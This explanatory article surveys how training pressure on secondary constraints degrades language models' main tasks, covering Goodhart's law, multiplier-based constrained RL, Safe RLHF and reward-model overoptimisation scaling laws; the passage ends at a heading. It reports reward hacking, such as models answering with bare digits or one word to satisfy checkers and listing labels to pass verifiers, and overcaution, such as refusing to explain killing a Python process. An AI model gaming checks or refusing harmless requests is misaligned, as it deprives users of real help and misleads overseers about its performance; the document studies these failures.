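# Over-optimisation of auxiliary constraints in trained AI systems

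## Main tasks, secondary constraints and too much pressure

Over-optimisation of auxiliary constraints is a fault that training can produce in an AI system. Developers often train a system both to do a main task, such as answering questions correctly, and to meet secondary constraints, such as a set format, a length limit, a polite tone or safety rules. When training pushes too hard on the constraints, the system's scores on them keep rising while it gets worse at the main task. Most research on the problem concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

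*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers sent DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a request that called for an explanation. Three other language models judged the reply and gave it an average of 9.33 out of 10. The researchers then repeated the request with the added requirement that the answer include exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the requirement, but the judges gave it 2.00.

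An explanation with five numbers can still be good. One bad reply doesn't prove that training taught the habit. Proving that requires comparing the same model before and after training, which Yoon and colleagues also did with other models.

In the example, the explanation is the *main task*, what the user or developer chiefly wants done. "Exactly five numbers" is an *auxiliary constraint*, a secondary specification of how to do it. This constraint comes from a test set in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). The paper also distinguishes a task, such as summarising, from the output constraints that a user attaches to it. A *checker* is a program or model that scores whether the output meets the constraint. A few lines of Python can count the numbers in an explanation, but many constraints are harder to check. *VerIF* (2025) describes a training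 set of 22,000 instances in which only 22.3 per cent of the constraints concerned length or keywords. The rest concerned format, content or style, where a program often cannot decide whether the output complies.

A checker's score is a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what people want but can differ from it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and counts a proxy as misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from the true objective. The five-number count is misspecified by this definition, since it ranks a bare string of digits above a fine explanation that contains six numbers. A *held-out measure* tracks performance but is not used in the training signal. Judges' ratings can serve as one, as long as nobody trains on them.

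*Over-optimisation* means continuing to train on a score after further gains in that score start to lower the held-out measure. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, define it more strictly as a regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward. Nobody observes the true reward directly, so in practice researchers have to use the held-out measure instead, which is also flawed.

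### How training applies the pressure

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions look like that. The example comes from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains the model on requests paired with good replies. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now it is trained only on the tokens of the reply. It learns to imitate the example replies, including any manner they share, and its own attempts are not graded at this stage.

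*Reinforcement learning* does grade them. Lambert's simplest illustration is a thermostat that begins by switching a heater on and off at random, earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and gradually learns to heat the room when it is cold. For a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature, and the whole reply is the action and receives a single score. The training procedure samples replies, shifts the model's probabilities towards those that scored well, and repeats. (GRPO, a common version, scores each reply relative to others sampled for the same prompt.) The update depends only on the score, so it doesn't favour an explanation over a string of digits that scores equally well. If long explanations tend to let in a sixth number, training will favour the digits.

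When a program cannot measure a quality directly, as with helpfulness, developers usually score it with a *reward model*. People or other models compare pairs of replies, and developers train the reward model to give each reply a score r that predicts those choices. Under the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a one-point lead raises the probability to about 73 per cent. The scores also reflect incidental features of the replies that judges preferred. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives length as an example. If informative answers also tend to be long, the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

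A *verifiable reward* comes from a program that checks the output, instead of from a learned judge. For example, a model asked for the sum of the primes below 20 gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. Lambert writes that most such set-ups in maths and coding don't use a reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation there. However, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, a 2026 study, examined models whose task was to work out a logical rule, such as that trains carrying red cars go east. The models trained on verifiable rewards stopped finding rules and listed each train's label instead. The lists passed because the program checked the labels accurately but didn't check whether the model had found a rule.

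Reinforcement learning does not by itself keep a model near its starting point, so developers usually add a penalty that does. They keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the *reference model*, and subtract more from the reward as the trained model's outputs drift further from the copy's. Because the starting model already writes sensible replies, developers expect a model that stays close to it to be less likely to repeat itself or switch languages, two of the breakdowns that Lambert lists. A heavier penalty holds the model closer but leaves it less room to increase its reward.

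*KL divergence* is the usual measure of that drift. One estimates it by sampling replies from the trained model and averaging ln(P(y)/Q(y)), where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to reply y. The exact divergence of P from Q is the sum over all replies of P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y)), measured in nats. Suppose the reference model opens half its replies with "Certainly" and half with "Sure", and the trained model, otherwise unchanged, always picks "Certainly". The divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. It is zero for identical models and rises sharply when the trained model gives replies that the reference model would almost never write. Aouad and colleagues treat the permitted divergence as a budget that limits optimisation pressure. However, the divergence measures only how far the model has moved and not whether the change was good, so a verbal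 tic and a habit of dodging the question could both score 0.69 nats.

### Why the main task suffers

A model may do its main task worse under a constraint because the constraint rules out better answers. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a request for a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary of a text will hardly ever fit that pattern, so even a perfect writer would lose some accuracy or grace. A user who asks for the pattern has accepted that loss, so it does not count as over-optimisation.

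However, a model can sacrifice too much of the main task to satisfy a constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues also consider a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. They report that many models would favour the recipe, whereas models trained on checker rewards tend to favour the rule. Even the best recipe that obeys the rule would probably be odd. Over-optimisation is any further loss of quality that training causes.

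Sometimes the check is at fault, because an output can satisfy it without serving the constraint's purpose or doing the task. One request in the study by Yoon and colleagues asked for an explanation of a short Python function, with no word repeated more than five times. Before reinforcement learning on checker rewards, the model wrote three sensible sentences that obeyed the rule and scored 7 out of 10. Afterwards it wrote only the word "config", which also obeys the rule but scored 1. The earlier answer was both decent and compliant, so the constraint itself cannot be to blame. When training produces answers like the second one, it is a plain case of over-optimisation, and much of the literature calls it reward hacking. The five-numbers reply is another example of this weakness in the check.

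Checking replies with a language model instead of a program does not remove the danger. *Precision over Diversity* (2026) found that a model judge passed many replies it should have failed, and that this led to severe reward hacking.

The remaining possibility is that the system enforces the constraint more strictly or more widely than anyone intended. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, answered the question "How can I kill a Python process?" by refusing to help with illegal or harmful activities. Killing a process means stopping a running program, which no sensible safety rule forbids. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes such refusals to the model's safety training, because teaching a model to refuse toxic prompts can also make it refuse harmless prompts that it treats as similar.

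A needless refusal counts as over-optimisation if safety training has kept raising the refusal score past the point where the model's overall usefulness starts to fall. But developers may also knowingly accept some excess caution in exchange for safety, in which case the refusals are part of an intended trade-off. *XSTest* (2023), a suite of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, accepts that this can be reasonable if the model becomes significantly safer. Lambert adds that well-known refusals of 2023 also reflected deployment settings such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. A refusal caused by the system prompt alone is not a result of too much training.

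### Goodhart's law

This idea is older than language models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. The most quoted version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article *‘Improving ratings’*, about audits of British universities.

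This can happen in more than one way. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the mild example of picking basketball players by height alone. Height correlates only loosely with ability, so the tallest candidates will not be the best. The worse case occurs when strong optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Weak optimisation may not reveal this problem beforehand. For example, most ordinary chatbot replies that contain exactly five numbers presumably also answer the question, and it takes a harder search to find one that consists of five numbers and nothing else.

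The effect of over-optimising a measure depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than G's, very large errors are common enough that the correlation between M and G turns negative among the top values of M, and maximising M does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that ξ is independent of G. It shows that dependence changes nothing essential when both have light tails, but it also constructs a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which over-optimisation occurs. A pass-or-fail checker has no literal power-law tail, but giving full marks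 to "config" is about as large an error as its scale allows.

### How this differs from overfitting

An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, measured in the same way. Lambert contrasts this with over-optimisation, in which the model does get better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't quite match the goal.

Pyatkin and colleagues found both overfitting and over-optimisation. Models in 2025 were overfitted to IFEval, a popular test built from 25 constraint templates. They commonly scored above 80 per cent on it, but leading models of the time scored below 50 per cent on 58 new constraints of the same general kind. Over-optimisation appeared when training on checker rewards made a model better at obeying constraints but worse, according to a judge, at answering the underlying requests. Training on a wider variety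 of constraints helped with unseen ones, but adding more counting functions does not fix over-optimisation, because none of them can detect that a reply has no content.

The distinction between overfitting and over-optimisation is not sharp. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) treats overfitting to a benchmark as an instance of Goodhart's law, on the reasonable ground that a fixed, finite test is itself a proxy for all the tasks outside it. As a working rule, fresh examples scored in the same way will expose overfitting, but detecting over-optimisation requires a different score.

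### What a constraint score leaves out

The program that counts numbers takes only the constraint and the reply as input, not the user's request, so every reply with five numbers gets the same mark, whether it explains the subject well or has no useful content. If the constraint rules out good answers, the score doesn't reflect the lost quality. If a faulty check passes empty replies, the score counts them as successes. If a model has learned to refuse too broadly, its score on harmful prompts will still look excellent, because that sample doesn't include the harmless requests it now refuses.

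Yoon and colleagues found that even where a model met the constraint both before and after training, the quality of its replies fell by an average of 1.26 points on the ten-point scale.

A held-out measure reveals such a loss but does not by itself identify the cause. Pyatkin and colleagues had their judge rate replies against the request with the constraint removed, and such a judge will mark down the alphabet summary for awkwardness that the user asked for. To separate quality lost because of the constraint itself from a failure of training, we need to know how good a compliant answer could have been. For the Python function, we have a compliant answer that the same model wrote before the training.

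## How a constraint enters the training signal

A program that counts numbers gives the same score to a good explanation and to a bare string of digits, so developers usually combine its score with a reward for the main task. Here q is the main-task reward and c is the constraint score, and higher is better for both. The rule for combining q and c determines how far training will reduce quality to increase compliance.

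The simplest rule is a *weighted sum*, q + λc, where λ is the constraint weight. With λ = 2, half a unit of c is worth as much as one unit of q. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that researchers training with several rewards have generally just added them up.

With a *gate*, the reward is q if c passes a threshold and zero otherwise, so high quality cannot make up for a failed check. Developers can also reverse the gate and reward the system for meeting the constraint only when it has succeeded at the main task.

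The developer can instead set a *required minimum* d for the average of c and train for the highest average q that keeps c's average at or above d. The training procedure then adjusts λ automatically, raising it while the average of c is below d and lowering it while the average is above d. A λ adjusted this way is called a *Lagrange multiplier*.

### Three responses and what they cost

Suppose a model could give three responses to a request. A is the best answer but mostly ignores the constraint, B is slightly worse but complies much better, and C complies perfectly but has little content.

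| Response | Quality q | Compliance c | q + λc at λ = 0 | at λ = 10 | at λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.2 | 9 | 11 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 0.8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| C | 3 | 1.0 | 3 | 13 | 33 |

Under a weighted sum, A scores highest until λ reaches about 1.67, where B's extra 0.6 of compliance makes up for being one point lower in quality than A (1 ÷ 0.6). B then scores highest until λ reaches 25, where C's extra 0.2 of compliance makes up for being five points lower in quality than B (5 ÷ 0.2).

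The last gains in compliance can therefore reduce quality the most. Raising compliance from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers quality by one point, and raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers quality by five. A developer who tries different weights may not notice this. Raising λ from 2 to 20 changes nothing, so the developer may well conclude that the setting hardly matters, but raising it further to 26 lowers quality from 8 to 3.

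If the developer instead requires an average c of 0.9, the model does best with an even mix of B and C, which has an average quality of 5.5. Mixing A with C can also reach 0.9, but seven of every eight replies must then be C, and the average quality is 3.75. A gate at 0.9 gives no reward for B, so the best remaining choice is C, with a quality of 3. The average requirement sacrifices less quality because it lets half the replies fall below 0.9. That may be fine for a polite tone, but not for output that another program has to read.

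The arithmetic is the same whatever kind of answer C is. C may be the best answer that a strict rule allows, in which case following the rule requires losing the five points. But if C is like the one-word answer "config", which satisfied a checker without explaining anything, the same λ achieves nothing of value. When training uses only the checker's score, the sum no longer includes q, and C scores highest at any positive weight.

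### How the multiplier settles

After each round of training, the procedure compares the average c with the required minimum d and applies

λ ← max(0, λ + α(d − average c)),

where α is a step size. If the model always gives B and d is 0.9, the shortfall is 0.1, so a step size of 10 raises λ by 1 per round. The max stops λ from going negative, which would penalise compliance. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, use the equivalent rule for violations, which have to stay below a limit.

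When this process settles, either the model meets the requirement exactly or λ has fallen to zero because the model can meet the requirement without giving up any reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) derives the same condition for agents with spending limits. If a budget's multiplier settles above zero, the agent overspends exactly as often as the developer permits. Fixed weights, by contrast, lead to one particular trade-off and have no mechanism for enforcing a threshold, as *Faithful GRPO* (2026), a study of models that reason about images, points out.

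The KL penalty from the previous section changes the picture somewhat. Training then maximises the average of q + λc minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given λ, the best policy (the model's rule for choosing responses) has an exact form:

P(y) = P_ref(y) × exp((q + λc)/β) / Z.

A response's probability is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its combined score. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy in the formula is optimal because the objective equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between the trained policy and that policy. The first term doesn't depend on the trained policy, and the divergence is smallest when the two policies are the same.

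Suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives A, B and C equally often. At λ = 20, the trained model gives B 73 per cent of the time and C 27 per cent, for an average c of about 0.85. At λ = 25, it gives B and C equally often and the average is 0.9. At λ = 30, the average is about 0.95. With the penalty, the model shifts gradually from B to C as λ increases, instead of switching suddenly. But if the reference model gives B ten times as often as C, λ must be about 36.5 for the average to reach 0.9, so a weight that works for one starting model may not work for another.

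Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that under this formula a heavier weight on safety never raises the average harm, so a binary search can find the right λ. They call this λ a *shadow price*. In the three-response example without the KL penalty, a λ of 25 means that raising the required average by 0.01 lowers quality by about a quarter of a point. A developer can read a high λ as a sign that stricter compliance would reduce quality substantially.

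The multiplier only automates the search for a weight. Developers must still choose the threshold, and a bad choice can itself cause over-optimisation. The standard theory assumes that some policy meets the requirement with room to spare. In the example, a required average of 1.0 leaves no room. As long as the model occasionally gives B, the average falls short and λ keeps rising. Developers can also use a multiplier to hold a reward model's score at its proxy point, the value beyond which further increases lower the held-out measure.

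A gate can also leave training with nothing to learn from, because if every sampled response fails the check, all of them score zero and none looks better than another. Girgis and colleagues saw this in a driving test. The test's official score multiplies several pass-or-fail safety terms by an average of softer terms such as progress and comfort, so one violation brings the score to zero. Their 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.651 on real scenes before reinforcement learning. It scored 0.612 after training directly on the official score, and 0.774 after training on the softer terms, using multipliers to require a 99 per cent success rate on each of three safety terms. With PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that trains a second network to predict rewards, the model scored 0.589 with the gate and 0.737 with multipliers.

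### Safe RLHF

Multipliers came to language models through safety training. In 2023 developers commonly used human preferences to train a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated these goals in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The paper uses the example question "How to become a serial killer". A full, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful, so a person who has to pick one overall winner must trade helpfulness off against harmlessness. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank pairs of answers on each quality independently and to label each answer safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm.

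Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a separate *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels are needed because rankings alone don't set a zero point. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, adding ten to both answers' scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, warn that an absolute threshold has no clear meaning until someone specifies the zero. The safety labels specify it in Safe RLHF, so harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below.

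Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint so that no response could have a positive harm score. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead and used a multiplier to enforce the limit. One of their stated aims was to "avoid over-optimizing for harmlessness". The multiplier reduces the penalty on harm once the model has become safe, whereas a fixed weight would keep it just as heavy. They applied the procedure three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and human evaluators found the result both more helpful and less harmful. Those human judgements are better evidence than a rise in the scores that training was maximising.

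Averaging the constraint lets safe replies offset dangerous ones. Nine very safe replies with a cost of −1 each and one dangerous reply with a cost of +9 average out at zero. In principle, a model could give a few harmful answers and still meet the constraint by refusing many harmless questions. Latham and Moharrami make the general point that such a guarantee covers the average over a particular distribution of prompts, not each prompt or response, and may fail when users ask different things.

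### Why the model and the multiplier can chase each other

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the model and updating λ, which can cause oscillation even with a well-chosen threshold. λ rises while the model violates the constraint. The model takes time to respond, so λ can rise higher than necessary and make the model overcautious. Then λ falls, the model drifts back into violations, and the cycle repeats.

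Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the mathematics with a game in which one side adjusts x to raise a product and the other adjusts y to lower it. In the simplest version, the product is xy and the solution is x = y = 0. Each step simultaneously changes x to x + αy and y to y − αx, where α is the step size. The distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + α²) at every step, so x and y spiral outwards. With α = 0.6, the distance grows by 17 per cent per step. If the two sides take turns, so that y responds to the new value of x, they circle the solution for moderate step sizes but still don't reach it.

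The usual theory guarantees only that the average over all the steps approaches the solution, but a developer releases the model from one step, normally the last. In the three-response example, a model that switched between always giving B and always giving C would average the required 0.9, but any single version would have a quality of 8 or 3, depending on when training stopped.

The KL penalty steadies the model but not the multiplier, so the problem remains. Li and colleagues show this in an example with two possible responses, where the riskier one may appear at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference model already gives the riskier response exactly 30 per cent of the time, which is also the optimum, yet standard updates with large steps failed to settle.

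Their remedy is to update λ using a predicted gap between the average and the requirement, calculated as twice the current gap minus the previous one. Suppose the shortfall was 0.10 at the last step and is 0.06 now. The method uses 0.02, so λ rises more slowly before the model reaches the target. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an idealised policy and its multiplier converge to the optimum at the final step. For a policy with a limited set of parameters, such as a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

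The experiment behind this remedy is less convincing than the proof. Li and colleagues deliberately trained the Alpaca model with steps large enough to make the standard method unstable. Their version ended with higher helpfulness and safety scores, but those scores came from learned reward and cost models, the same kind of score that training maximised. The result shows that the new method optimises proxies more steadily, but no person or independent judge checked whether the answers were better.

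Chittepu and colleagues found that the measured effect of a harm penalty depended on how the answers were scored. Without changing the model's weights, their procedure samples several answers and picks the one with the highest helpfulness score minus λ times its harm score. For a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, they calibrated λ at 0.6. When learned reward and cost models scored the answers, those chosen with λ at zero were very harmful, while raising λ to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10, the choice of λ made almost no difference.

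Chittepu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the learned models, so it may have been rating general quality in both cases. That is plausible, but part of the trade-off may also exist only in the learned scores. Human ratings of the two qualities could help test these explanations.

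Other researchers use simpler ways to stabilise the multiplier. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that read images, updates the logarithm of λ so that λ cannot go negative, and estimates the cost with a moving average. It also divides the combined training loss by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't cause a large training step. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead. Latham and Moharrami use the exact formula for the best policy at each λ, so they only have to search for λ. They acknowledge that being able to do such exact calculations is a substantial assumption for open-ended text, where nobody can list every possible response.

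### How GRPO can magnify a small weight

The discussion so far assumes that a constraint's weight determines its influence on training, which may not hold under GRPO. GRPO treats the answers sampled for one prompt as a group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

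Suppose a model gives four answers to a maths question, each correct answer earns 1, and correct formatting earns a bonus of 0.1. All four answers are correct and two have the right format. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, with a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the bonus were 1 instead of 0.1, the rewards would be 2, 2, 1 and 1 but the advantages would be the same, so the small weight has no effect here.

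Now suppose that two of the answers are correct and two are wrong, and that one correct answer and one wrong answer are in the right format. The rewards are 1.1, 1.0, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages are about +1.09, +0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. Correctness adds about 2.0 to the advantage and the right format adds about 0.2, which is the ten-to-one ratio the developer chose.

The bonus thus keeps its intended size when a group contains both correct and wrong answers, but grows tenfold when the answers are all correct or all wrong. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of correct answers, so more of the training pressure comes from the format. If a question is too hard for the model and all four answers are wrong, GRPO pushes just as strongly towards wrong answers in the right format, unless a gate withholds the bonus from them.

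Girgis and colleagues give a general formula for the effective weight on a constraint when GRPO divides the combined reward by its standard deviation. The weight is λ × σ_c / σ_S, where σ_c is the standard deviation of the constraint score within the group and σ_S is that of the combined reward. This gives 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 1 for the group of correct answers and 0.1 × 0.5 / 0.5025 ≈ 0.1 for the mixed group.

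The distortion can make enforcement too strong or too weak. In a small grid world, Girgis and colleagues allowed an agent to step on lava or run its battery low in 1 per cent of cases. With ordinary GRPO, both rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small, so the agent complied far more strictly than required. In the driving test, enforcement was too weak. Before reinforcement learning, the model stayed within the drivable area in 78.9 per cent of real scenes. Training with a hand-tuned weight of 0.8 on that requirement, out of a total of 1, reduced the figure to 64.3 per cent, while progress along the route increased.

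### Normalising each reward separately

One remedy is to standardise each reward within the group before applying the weights. In the example, formatting would then contribute +0.1 or −0.1 in both groups, while correctness would contribute +1 or −1 in the mixed group and nothing in the group where every answer is correct. GDPO, by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, works this way and then rescales the totals across the training batch. *Faithful GRPO* also standardises each reward separately, with multipliers as the weights, and so do Girgis and colleagues. In the driving test, standardising the rewards separately with the same hand-tuned weights raised the share of scenes in which the model stayed in the drivable area from 64.3 to 76.5 per cent.

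Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on a task in which a model has to call software tools correctly and in a set format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. They also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Accuracy hardly changed, but the model got the format right 0 per cent of the time. The budget study also leaves out the division, on the ground that dividing distorts the multiplier's intended effect, so researchers have not settled whether to keep it.

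Separate standardisation reduced the harm to the main task in maths training with a limit of 4,000 tokens, but did not always prevent it. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 29.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, before this training, 23.1 after GRPO and 29.4 after GDPO. A stronger Qwen model fell from 63.7 to 54.6 with GRPO and to 56.9 with GDPO.

Reducing the weight on the limit did not help much either. Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. They explain that staying short is much easier to learn than being right, so the model learns it first at almost any weight. In the three-response example, B likewise remains the best choice for every λ between 1.67 and 25.

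Liu and colleagues got better results by gating the length reward, so that a short answer earned it only if it was also correct. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the original model's 55.4. The share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent, but remained far below the original model's 85.6.

Girgis and colleagues protected the main task by making it the constraint. In a test on school maths problems, they rewarded short answers and used multipliers to enforce correctness and valid output. Their 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7 per cent right with about 257 tokens per answer. GDPO produced answers half as long but got only 76.8 per cent right. A multiplier with ordinary GRPO standardisation got 73.1 per cent, so the multiplier alone was not enough. PPO with a multiplier reached 89.1 per cent at this size but did much worse than their method with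 smaller models.

### CONCUR

Separate standardisation leaves one problem unsolved, because it stretches every difference, however small, to the same scale. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight answers and equal weights on correctness and length. If all eight are correct and one has a slightly worse length score, that answer receives −2.47, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.01. If four are correct and four are wrong, and the gate gives wrong answers no credit for length, each wrong answer receives −1.87, so a trivial difference in length can be penalised more heavily than an error.

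CONCUR keeps each constraint's score but adjusts it to agree with the main task. An answer that does better on the main task cannot receive a lower constraint score than one that does worse. If the better of two essays has the worse length score, CONCUR gives both the average of their length scores, so length no longer affects how they compare. Answers with a perfect main-task score must also receive equal constraint scores, so length has no effect within a group of correct maths answers. CONCUR picks the scores closest to the originals that meet both conditions.

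The second condition is debatable, because there is a case for preferring short answers when every answer is correct. But a habit of brevity learned on easy questions may carry over to hard ones that need more work. Leng and colleagues compared CONCUR with PAPO, which does let a secondary reward rank the correct answers. On all three models they tested, PAPO had the lowest maths score of the seven existing methods.

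Each model trained on a mixture of maths, code, instruction following and writing. Every task had a length reward, and writing also had a reward-model score. The table gives average scores over 15 benchmarks for the simpler of two versions of CONCUR, with the maths average in brackets.

| Starting model | GRPO | GDPO | CONCUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.7 (41.6) | 54.3 (41.3) | 58.7 (48.8) |
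| Qwen3-8B-Base | 57.9 (45.7) | 58.4 (46.6) | 64.0 (56.4) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | 55.3 (50.9) | 53.9 (50.2) | 59.1 (56.5) |

GDPO does no better than GRPO overall in this comparison, which tempers the results of Liu and colleagues. Most of CONCUR's gain comes from maths. That gain depends on the rule about perfect scores, since in an ablation a variant without the rule scored at least 6.6 points lower on maths.

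Leng and colleagues also tried dropping the secondary rewards altogether, which is the simplest remedy. Maths scores improved by more than seven points over GDPO on every model, but writing scores fell by more than four, so at least some of those rewards were useful. Halving their weight recovered far less of the maths score than dropping them did. CONCUR kept most of the maths gain without the loss in writing and had the best overall average, although dropping the rewards gave better maths and code results for the OLMo model.

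The maths and code scores are fairly solid because they are based on checkable answers. The writing scores are weaker evidence because they come from the same judge model that supplied rewards during training. A second judge from another model family also preferred CONCUR to GDPO on writing, but by a smaller margin, and for the OLMo model it placed CONCUR below five of the seven existing methods. All the results come from one mixture of tasks, in which four of the five secondary rewards concern length. The benchmarks don't measure how well the models kept to those lengths. During training, CONCUR's models kept to them better than models trained without the secondary rewards, but on maths and writing their length scores still ended lower than before training.

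## Reward-model experiments: when a higher score stops helping

The three-response example assumed we know how good each response is. In real training we don't, so researchers have to measure where a higher score stops helping. Asking people to judge the model at every stage of training would be expensive, so in 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a large reward model instead. Most later experiments copy their design, described in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

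### A large model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the *gold* model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Optimisation used only a proxy's score, so the gold score, which took little computation, served as a held-out measure.

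They optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning with PPO and using *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training the model further. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell.

The gold model stands in for human judgment. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the design therefore measures the gap between the proxy and the gold labels, but not any gap between those labels and what people want. Some tasks don't need a stand-in because their answers can be checked directly. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studies models that are rewarded for sounding like a lawyer when they answer yes-or-no legal questions, so correctness can serve as the held-out measure.

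### Where the gain peaks

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R(d) be the gain in gold score. For reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where log is the natural logarithm. The constant α reflects how much the gold score gains at first, and β how quickly further optimisation eats into the gain. The formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

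The gain peaks where the slope of R is zero. The slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 (a KL divergence of 7.4 nats). It falls back to zero when log d = α/β, at d = 7.39 (54.6 nats). Beyond that point, the model is worse than before training, even though its proxy score is still rising.

Whatever the values of α and β, a model that stops at half the distance at which the curve peaks gets 85 per cent of the maximum gain, while one that goes to twice that distance gets 61 per cent. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies therefore has reason to stop early.

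For best-of-n sampling, the formula is R(d) = d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 replies gives about 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The prediction held, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

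Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for every proxy size, while β fell steadily as the proxies grew. In the example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and raises the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79. The size of the model being trained mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

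Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in gold score, because the Goodhart effect it produces is too weak. If quality were also normally distributed, with the same variance as the error, each extra point of proxy score would still add half a point of gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on.

### What a KL penalty does

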